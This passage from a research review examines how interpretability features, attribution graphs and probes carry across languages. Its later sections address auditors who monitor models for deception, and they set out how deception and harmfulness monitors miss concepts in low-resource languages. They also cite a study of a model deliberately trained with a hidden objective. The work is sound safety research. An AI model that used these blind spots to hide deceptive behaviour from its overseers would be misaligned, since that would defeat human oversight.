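They also report that 77–84% of the language-specific features for the other languages overlap with those for English. These figures can't come from the paper's definition, which requires at least half of a feature's active sequences to be in the language. A feature could meet that requirement for both English and French only if its active sequences were split exactly 50–50, so the overlap should be close to zero. The figures therefore can't be used as evidence of sharing.

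### Why did the models do worse in Arabic?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages come less from missing circuits than from tokenization and weak feature activations. The evidence for tokenization is fairly good. Their tokenizer uses 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, and 89% of the Arabic tokens are meaningless fragments, compared with 58% in English. For example, it splits the Arabic word for radar into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". In their graphs, much of the computation in the first few layers puts such words back together.

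Languages that the tokenizer split more finely had weaker connections from their tokens to the features needed for the answer (a correlation of −0.82). But the study covered only five languages, so any effect of splitting is hard to separate from other differences between languages such as Arabic and English.

Equal amounts of training text in each language didn't prevent the splitting. The paper's main text attributes it to a bias towards English in the tokenizer, but an appendix finds that the tokenizer allocates its vocabulary fairly and attributes the splitting to the structure of Arabic words instead. Either way, the splitting is separate from any gap in the dictionary.

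The evidence that no circuits are missing is less convincing. The model trained on 90% English text failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and the graph for that prompt contained no group of features for men and women. The graphs for languages in which the model succeeded did contain this group. It also appeared in the Arabic graphs when English made up no more than half of the training text.

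The dictionary is an unlikely cause here because the CLT was trained on as much Arabic text as English. The model may never have connected the Arabic prompt to these features, or it may have activated them so weakly that pruning removed them. We can't tell which from the graphs alone, but we could from the unpruned activations.

Harrasse and colleagues corrected the model's answer by adding the directions of the men-and-women features and subtracting those of features for repeating "men". This shows that the model's later layers can turn these directions into the right Arabic word, but not that the model had a complete circuit for the Arabic prompt. They also tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, which made success more likely.

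In another task, the model had to name the category that several sports belong to. It failed only in Arabic, even though its training text was balanced. As before, strengthening a group of sports features corrected the answer. Weak activation is a better explanation here, because the relevant features only had to be strengthened.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models separately on Arabic, Chinese and German, then continued training the CLT on each new model's activations. Features changed most in the late layers, and the researchers concluded that the model had most to improve there. But further training could change a CLT's features even if the model stayed the same. They could measure that effect by training the CLT for equally long on the original model's activations.

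### Limits of a balanced dictionary

Harrasse and colleagues changed the model's language mix but kept the CLT's mix balanced. This makes their evidence for shared features stronger than evidence from a mostly English dictionary.

But they never tested a mostly English dictionary, the kind most researchers use. With a 90% English mix, a CLT's 200 million training tokens would include about 5 million tokens of Arabic instead of 40 million. We don't know whether the graphs would then show more sharing, less sharing or just larger errors.

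A balanced dictionary may also favour shared features, because a direction the model uses in all five languages occurs more often than one it uses in a single language. This matters most for small dictionaries, and these CLTs were fairly small, with 24,576 features per layer and an L0 of about 10. Training could stop once they explained 70% of the variance, and the unexplained variance could be disproportionately language-specific.

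The replacement scores were consistently between 0.75 and 0.8, but Harrasse and colleagues don't break them down by language. A separate score for Arabic would be particularly useful, since it is the language whose circuits look incomplete.

None of the five languages is truly low-resource. Arabic was scarce in the training data of the most English-heavy model, but researchers can still find good Arabic text to train and test a dictionary. They may not be able to for a language like Yoruba, so we can't assume the Arabic results apply to it.

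### A layer map that needs no dictionary

Qian and Scherrer avoided the coverage problem in their main experiments by copying whole activations between prompts. For each sentence, they found one translation direction the model handled well and another it handled badly, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the same position in the failing one, one layer at a time.

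An improvement could come from the sentence's content or only from the instruction to write English. To distinguish these, two control tests used activations from an unrelated sentence and activations averaged over many sentences. Content should help only when the activations come from the matching sentence.

In Gemma 3 4B, copied activations had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16, they switched the output into English whether or not the sentences matched. When the successful translation was into English, this raised the output's overlap with the correct English text by about 28 points out of 100 in both cases.

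Content began to matter at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same language, an activation from the matching sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points, and one from an unrelated sentence made it 2.4 points worse. The language of the final output became separable from closely related alternatives, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, only around layer 24. The same order appeared in two other models:

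| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

These results support two findings from the circuits traced with dictionaries. They suggest that English is a default in the models themselves, and they locate the choice of a specific language in the late layers, where Harrasse and colleagues found language features. The models differ from Claude, so the results make Anthropic's account of the English default more plausible but don't confirm it.

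Activation-copying experiments are less conclusive about shared meaning. Qian and Scherrer also used multiple-choice reading questions that a model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. At layer 17 of Gemma, copying the activation from the correct run raised accuracy to 71%, while copying one from another question gave 26%, about chance. But the copied activation may already contain the answer letter, which is the same in both languages. In translation, it may similarly contain the first English words of the answer rather than a meaning shared by the two source languages.

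The languages include Kashmiri and Khmer, which makes this the widest causal evidence here. Translations into Khmer followed the general order, with a late and incomplete switch to the other language. Translations into Kashmiri did not. Activations from matching and unrelated sentences all switched the output at layer 17, with no separation between language and content. The model's translations into Kashmiri averaged only 0.13 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's weakness in Kashmiri is enough to explain this result, so a better dictionary might not reveal a clear circuit.

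Qian and Scherrer's feature experiments depend on a dictionary, and their results only partly agree with the layer map. In Gemma, removing the features specific to a sentence improved the English output by 4.6 points at layer 16 but worsened it by 3.6 points at layer 17, which fits the idea that content starts to matter at layer 17. But Qian and Scherrer couldn't reproduce the switch to English with features, so a graph built from those features might miss it.

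### Using English features to improve reasoning in other languages

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tested whether features from successful English reasoning could help models reason in Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one pretrained SAE at layer 20 of each.

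They started with problems that a model solved in English but not in the target language. They recorded the strongest feature at each token of its written reasoning and kept features that appeared in the English solutions but never in the failed ones. To avoid general features of written English, they discarded the most frequent half and the rarest tenth. They then added the remaining features' directions to the model's activations while it reasoned in the target language. They scaled each direction by how much more active its feature was in correct English solutions than in correct solutions in the target language.

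The improvement is the share of the gap to English that the intervention closed:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with added features} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{English accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Language | Original accuracy | With added features | English accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, advanced mathematics | Thai | 48.2% | 49.2% | 56.9% | 11% |
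| Gemma, advanced mathematics | Korean | 49.2% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 42% |
| Gemma, advanced mathematics | Vietnamese | 48.2% | 51.8% | 56.9% | 41% |
| Gemma, school mathematics | Swahili | 75.6% | 79.2% | 89.6% | 26% |
| Qwen, school mathematics | Swahili | 15.2% | 19.6% | 95.2% | 6% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The advanced test has 311 problems, so the improvement is three more correct answers in Thai and ten more in Korean. Song and colleagues also chose and tested the features on the same benchmarks, so the gains could be smaller on new problems.

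Adding random features lowered accuracy in Thai and Korean but raised it to 52.3% in Vietnamese, slightly more than the selected features did. This weakens the claim that the improvement in Vietnamese depends on transferring particular reasoning features.

Removing the selected features while the model worked in English gave clearer results, with accuracy falling from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%, depending on the target language used to choose the features. Removing random features lowered it only to between 55.1% and 55.5%. The selected features therefore seem to matter for reasoning in English, even if they don't always explain the gain in another language.

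Of the 28 features that Song and colleagues selected for English and Korean, 25 fired in both languages. Several responded to general ideas such as quantity and equality, and most fired more weakly in Korean. Song and colleagues interpret the weaker firing as a sign that Korean prompts don't activate the model's reasoning abilities enough.

The cause could instead be a dictionary whose features match the other language badly, as it could be for the weak activations that Sin and colleagues found in Gemma 2. The selection method also makes this result more likely, because it keeps features that are never the strongest in the failed Korean solutions.

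The changes in accuracy are evidence about the model, but explaining them by particular features depends on the dictionary. Adding the average difference between English and Korean activations, without any SAE, would show whether selecting features helps. Qwen's results in Swahili suggest that the method can't do much where the model is weak.

### Circuits in low-resource languages and specialised subjects

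*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) looks for circuits in low-resource languages, where models do badly. It adapts contextual decomposition to ordinary text in these languages. This method separates each activation into parts that are relevant and irrelevant to a task, so it doesn't need a feature dictionary. The study then fine-tunes the circuit it finds and compares the result with fine-tuning other parts of the model. This shows that circuit research on low-resource languages is possible, but it doesn't test whether attribution graphs work on them.

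*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) studies questions that need several facts and that a model can answer in English but not in another language. It examines whether the model lacks the facts or fails to retrieve them, and looks for circuits that the languages share. *The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese in multilingual and monolingual models, and finds evidence of a common circuit for grammatical processes found in both languages. This adds to the evidence that the sharing is real, but both languages are high-resource, so it doesn't show whether the sharing extends to rarer ones.

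For specialised subjects, the best examples are Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of medical reasoning in English. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and had to suggest one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the graph contained several features for it.

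When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's suggested question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder problems that were also among its candidate diagnoses. So a large dictionary can contain useful features for a specialised subject, at least for a well-known condition.

Another medical graph was harder to interpret. The model suggested asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. Its features for a heart attack and related conditions received only weak input from the features for his symptoms. The dictionary could be missing features, some steps could depend on attention, or the model could simply associate such questions with chest pain.

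No published study seems to have kept a model fixed, trained its transcoders on different language mixes and traced the same prompts with each. Al Ghussin and colleagues varied the language mix for SAEs, but used them for steering rather than circuit tracing. As for the type of text, Lindsey and colleagues report that their dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features, much like the SAEs mentioned earlier. Graphs built with those dictionaries could easily have missed how the model refuses requests.

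## What should an auditor of a model used in many languages conclude?

A worrying feature that is active is nearly as informative on Serbian text as on English text. But an inactive feature is much weaker evidence in Serbian, and for a language like Yoruba we have no good estimate of how much weaker.

### How do auditors use features?

Auditors use features in three main ways. They can search for a concept, for example by checking whether any feature for deception is active while the model answers a question. They can monitor a known feature and flag the conversations in which it fires. Or they can start from one strange answer and look for the features that caused it.

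Anthropic tested this kind of search by deliberately training a model to have a hidden objective and having four teams investigate it in a blind exercise. Their techniques included SAEs, analysis of the training data and behavioural tests. Anthropic also experimented with SAE features and attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card, the report released with the model in 2026.

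*White-Box Interpretability* is a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which active features affected the output. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

It is unclear whether Anthropic repeated any of these feature checks in languages other than English. Without such a check, an auditor has no reason to assume that a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" works equally well in every language Claude can write.

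Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compares the values Claude expresses in real conversations in different languages. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company analysed more than 300,000 conversations and found systematic differences between languages. Another Claude model labelled the values, and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that language had biased the labels. The study is about what Claude writes, so it can't show whether the features work in those languages.

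### What can an auditor learn from an inactive feature?

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 passages that all contain the concept a feature is supposed to detect. At the layer-53 miss rates Karne measured, the feature would stay inactive on about 73 of them if they were in English and 346 if they were in Serbian Cyrillic.

In practice, the auditor doesn't know which passages contain the concept. Suppose one passage in ten does, and the feature also fires on 4% of unrelated passages in both languages, as it did in Serbian Cyrillic. The table gives the chance that a passage contains the concept:

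| What the auditor knows | English | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | 10% | 10% |
| The feature is active | 72% | 64% |
| The feature is inactive | 0.8% | 3.9% |

An active feature is therefore almost as informative in Serbian as in English, but an inactive one leaves more than four times as much risk in Serbian.

Checking more passages helps if the misses are independent. The chance of missing five relevant Serbian passages in a row would then be 0.5%, about the same as for two English passages. But misses often have a common cause. If the feature never responds to the usual Serbian word for a concept, it could miss all 1,000 passages that use the word.

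The expected number of misses also depends on the layer. Karne's layer 40 is about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-3-27B, and there the auditor would expect 91 misses in English and 259 in Serbian Cyrillic. Claude is a different model with a different dictionary, so its miss rates could be higher or lower.

These numbers illustrate the problem but don't measure how well safety monitoring works. Karne's sentences were mostly about travel, science, history and politics, and the features that missed Serbian sentences had labels such as "Olympic athletes", "political leaders" and "diseases and conditions". Karne mentions a "deception" feature only as a hypothetical example.

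The miss rate was higher in Cyrillic than in Latin script for every topic category, so safety topics might well show the same gap. However, a sentence about disease usually names the disease, while deception is often implied by a whole conversation, so features for deception could be less reliable even in English. The gap between English and Serbian is also an upper limit, as explained earlier.

### Do detectors built from several features work better?

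An auditor can train a classifier on many features at once instead of relying on one feature's label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared such classifiers with ordinary probes, which use the model's activations directly. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks and used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

Each classifier's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

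One study tested SAE classifiers and ordinary probes on eight tasks using examples unlike the training data. Three of the tasks changed the language. Across the eight tasks, the ordinary probes generally held up better than the SAE classifiers. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations.

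The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it didn't fire on the French one. French has plenty of text online, so a feature can fail even in a well-resourced language.

Most of the classifier's loss on French came from relevant features that didn't respond to French. When the researchers removed the features whose labels seemed to have nothing to do with living rooms, the AUC on French rose by only 0.024.

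In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success detecting toxic comments. They added up each feature's activations over all the tokens in a comment, recorded whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on the results. They measured performance with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

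Classifiers trained on English scored 15–20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained in those languages. The other languages were Spanish, Russian, Chinese and either French or German (the paper is inconsistent about which), so we can't infer from this result how large the loss would be in a low-resource language. Translating the comments into English didn't solve this, because the English-trained classifiers did better on the original text in related languages.

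The SAE classifiers reached higher peak scores than ordinary probes in this study, but their results varied more. Part of their advantage probably came from using every token, while the ordinary probes used only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers won on 19.6% of datasets when only they could use all tokens, but on just 8.7% when ordinary probes could too.

A change in subject matter causes similar problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used English questions to look for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question. On questions about text passages, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for ordinary probes.

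They then tested the same features and probes on other kinds of questions. Both did well on equations and poorly on some other tests. A few features worked on questions about celebrities, where the ordinary probe did badly, but these features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining more features improved accuracy on the original kind of question, but did no better than the best single feature on other kinds.

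In an earlier layer, the dictionary had good features for several of the other tests, but the search on text passages hadn't found them. An auditor who searches only with English examples could similarly overlook a feature that works in Serbian. Searching again with Serbian examples would take less work than training a new dictionary and would help show whether a new one is necessary.

### Do ordinary probes also fail in low-resource languages?

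If the dictionary were the only problem, ordinary probes would work well in every language the model understands. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, partly because researchers have tested very different things.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests in ten high-resource languages, then used that difference as a direction to score requests in other languages, including Yoruba, Swahili, Amharic and Khmer.

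In most languages the AUC was above 0.85, and even the lowest scores were far above chance. The models therefore have some usable information about harmfulness in these languages, although they refuse harmful requests less reliably there.

However, harmful requests in low-resource languages got lower scores, so a threshold chosen for English can miss them. Suppose harmful requests in English score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, and the auditor sets the threshold at 5. If the scores in Swahili are about 4 and 0, the probe still separates the two groups but flags almost nothing. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

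SAE features can have the same problem, because many dictionaries set a fixed threshold for each feature. An auditor could check for this by comparing a feature's pre-threshold value on relevant and unrelated Serbian passages. If the value is consistently higher on the relevant ones, the feature still carries useful information, even if it never fires.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such tests are too easy. A probe can separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions by picking up on alarming words, without detecting whether the request is really harmful. They trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary instructions as the harmless examples and then with harmless requests that sound dangerous. These are some of their AUC scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

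| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the harder test, the probe is almost perfect in Spanish and close to chance in Amharic. A second model gave similar results. The probe doesn't use a dictionary, so dictionary gaps can't explain the drop.

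Tokenization might explain part of the drop. Once Balani and Panda accounted for translation quality and tokens per word, the effect of a language's resources was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, though, the test could easily miss a real effect. Hindi needs about as many tokens per word as Amharic but had a much smaller drop, so tokenization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

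Poor translation could also contribute to Telugu's large drop, since a small translation model produced all the prompts. But Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation quality scores without a large drop. The description of the harder test is confusing because it calls both the "harmful" and the harmless requests safe.

Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harmfulness gets worse in low-resource languages. They may be right, but a probe trained only on English can't establish this, because the model might represent harmfulness well in Amharic but along a different direction. Training a probe on Amharic and repeating the harder test would help distinguish these explanations.

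Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used prompts that native speakers had corrected and adapted to local culture in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then measured how much of the English difference was also present in the other language:

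$$\text{Retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the difference for English and $r_{\text{target}}$ is the difference for the other language. At layer 16 of three models, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language combinations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

This can be consistent with the high AUC scores that Aziz and colleagues found, because a small difference can still separate two groups if the scores within each group vary little. Suppose the difference is 10 in English and 1 in Twi, a retained share of 10%. If the Twi scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is 0.92. With a standard deviation of 2, the AUC is only 0.64.

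This can't explain all the results, because the retained share was negative in half of the combinations with literally translated prompts. A negative share means harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average. The studies also used different prompts and layers. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages to find their direction, while Oppong and colleagues used only English. Running both measures on the same prompts and layers would show how much the studies really disagree.

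Probes for other concepts may do better. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* that in low-resource languages, the models' accuracy on questions often dropped several times as much as the accuracy of the detectors that flagged their false answers. But the detectors didn't transfer well to a language without training examples in it.

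An auditor should therefore collect some examples in each language even when using ordinary probes. A few examples may be enough to adjust a probe's threshold, but finding a new direction would take more.

### What should an auditor report for each language?

An auditor could report these measures separately for each language:

| Measure | What the auditor needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, with L0 | Text of the same kind in each language | The features may have the wrong meaning |
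| Error share in attribution graphs | Translations of the same prompts | The graph may leave out steps without a large error |
| Miss rate | Passages about the concept, with the same meaning in each language | Another feature may represent the concept instead |
| False alarm rate | Harmless passages that resemble the harmful ones | The examples may not cover how people really write |
| AUC of an ordinary probe | Labelled examples in each language | The model may not use the information |

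The miss rate is the most directly useful measure for monitoring, and the other measures help explain a high miss rate. If a probe trained in the target language detects the concept but the feature doesn't, the auditor should look for a better feature or retrain the dictionary. To support a claim about a circuit, the auditor would also need the interventions described earlier.

An auditor needs a fairly large sample to estimate a miss rate usefully. If the true rate is 35%, a test on 50 independent passages has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and one on 300 passages has a margin of about 5. Testing the same features repeatedly adds less information than testing new ones. Karne had 1,392 feature-sentence pairs at layer 53, but the margin for Serbian Cyrillic was still about 4 points, compared with about 2.5 if every pair had been independent.

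Native speakers should check the test passages. In Karne's study, they corrected the meaning of 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases. The corrections were mostly small and made little difference to the main results. But in a safety test, a mistranslated word could turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The feature would then correctly stay inactive, and the auditor would count that as a miss.

Auditors also need to test the model's behaviour, ideally with prompts written by native speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated safety systems, explains why translated English prompts aren't enough. Some harms are specific to a local context, so a translated test set may omit them. Many multilingual safety filters also rely heavily on machine-translated English data, so they may miss the same harms as the test.

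Native speakers should also judge at least some of the answers. The same review describes a test in 28 languages in which language models struggled to recognise harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias. An auditor who uses a language model as the judge should report how closely it agrees with native speakers in each language.

Comparing behaviour with feature activity can reveal problems that neither test would find alone. If native speakers find deceptive answers in Serbian but the deception feature stays inactive, the feature isn't a reliable monitor for Serbian. If the feature fires often but the answers look harmless, the auditor should read those conversations more closely. If the feature stays inactive and the answers look harmless, the auditor can be somewhat reassured, depending on the miss rate.

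The final report should state a separate conclusion for each language. For example, it might say that the auditors found no sign of deception in English, that the deception feature missed a third of the test passages in Serbian, and that they didn't test Yoruba. Reporting "no sign of deception" for all three languages would be misleading.

### Does an English audit tell us anything about other languages?

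A developer could reply that models share many features across languages, so a thorough English audit already covers much of what the model does in other languages. Good evidence supports a limited version of this argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features in English, French and Chinese, and features that Karne selected without using Serbian fired on about two-thirds of the matching Serbian Cyrillic sentences even at the worst layer. Directions learned from high-resource languages also help detect harmful requests in Yoruba and Swahili.

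An auditor who finds a problem in English has good reason to look for it in other languages. A feature that makes the model deceive users in English could well do the same in French.

It is risky to assume that a model is safe in Yoruba because an English audit found no problems. The relevant feature might not fire in Yoruba, and a probe that works on easy examples might fail on harder ones. The model could also behave differently in Yoruba, which even a perfect English audit would miss.

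An English audit is probably more informative about languages that resemble English. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested across 14 languages how much training data in one language helps detect hate speech in another. Of the factors they measured, similarity between the languages best predicted success. They didn't study features or activation probes, but if the same holds for those, an English audit would be a better guide to Dutch than to Yoruba.

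If auditors can test only a few languages, they should include some that are unlike English and have little text online. Testing French, German and Spanish would add less information about Yoruba than testing Swahili or Hausa, even though Yoruba isn't closely related to either.
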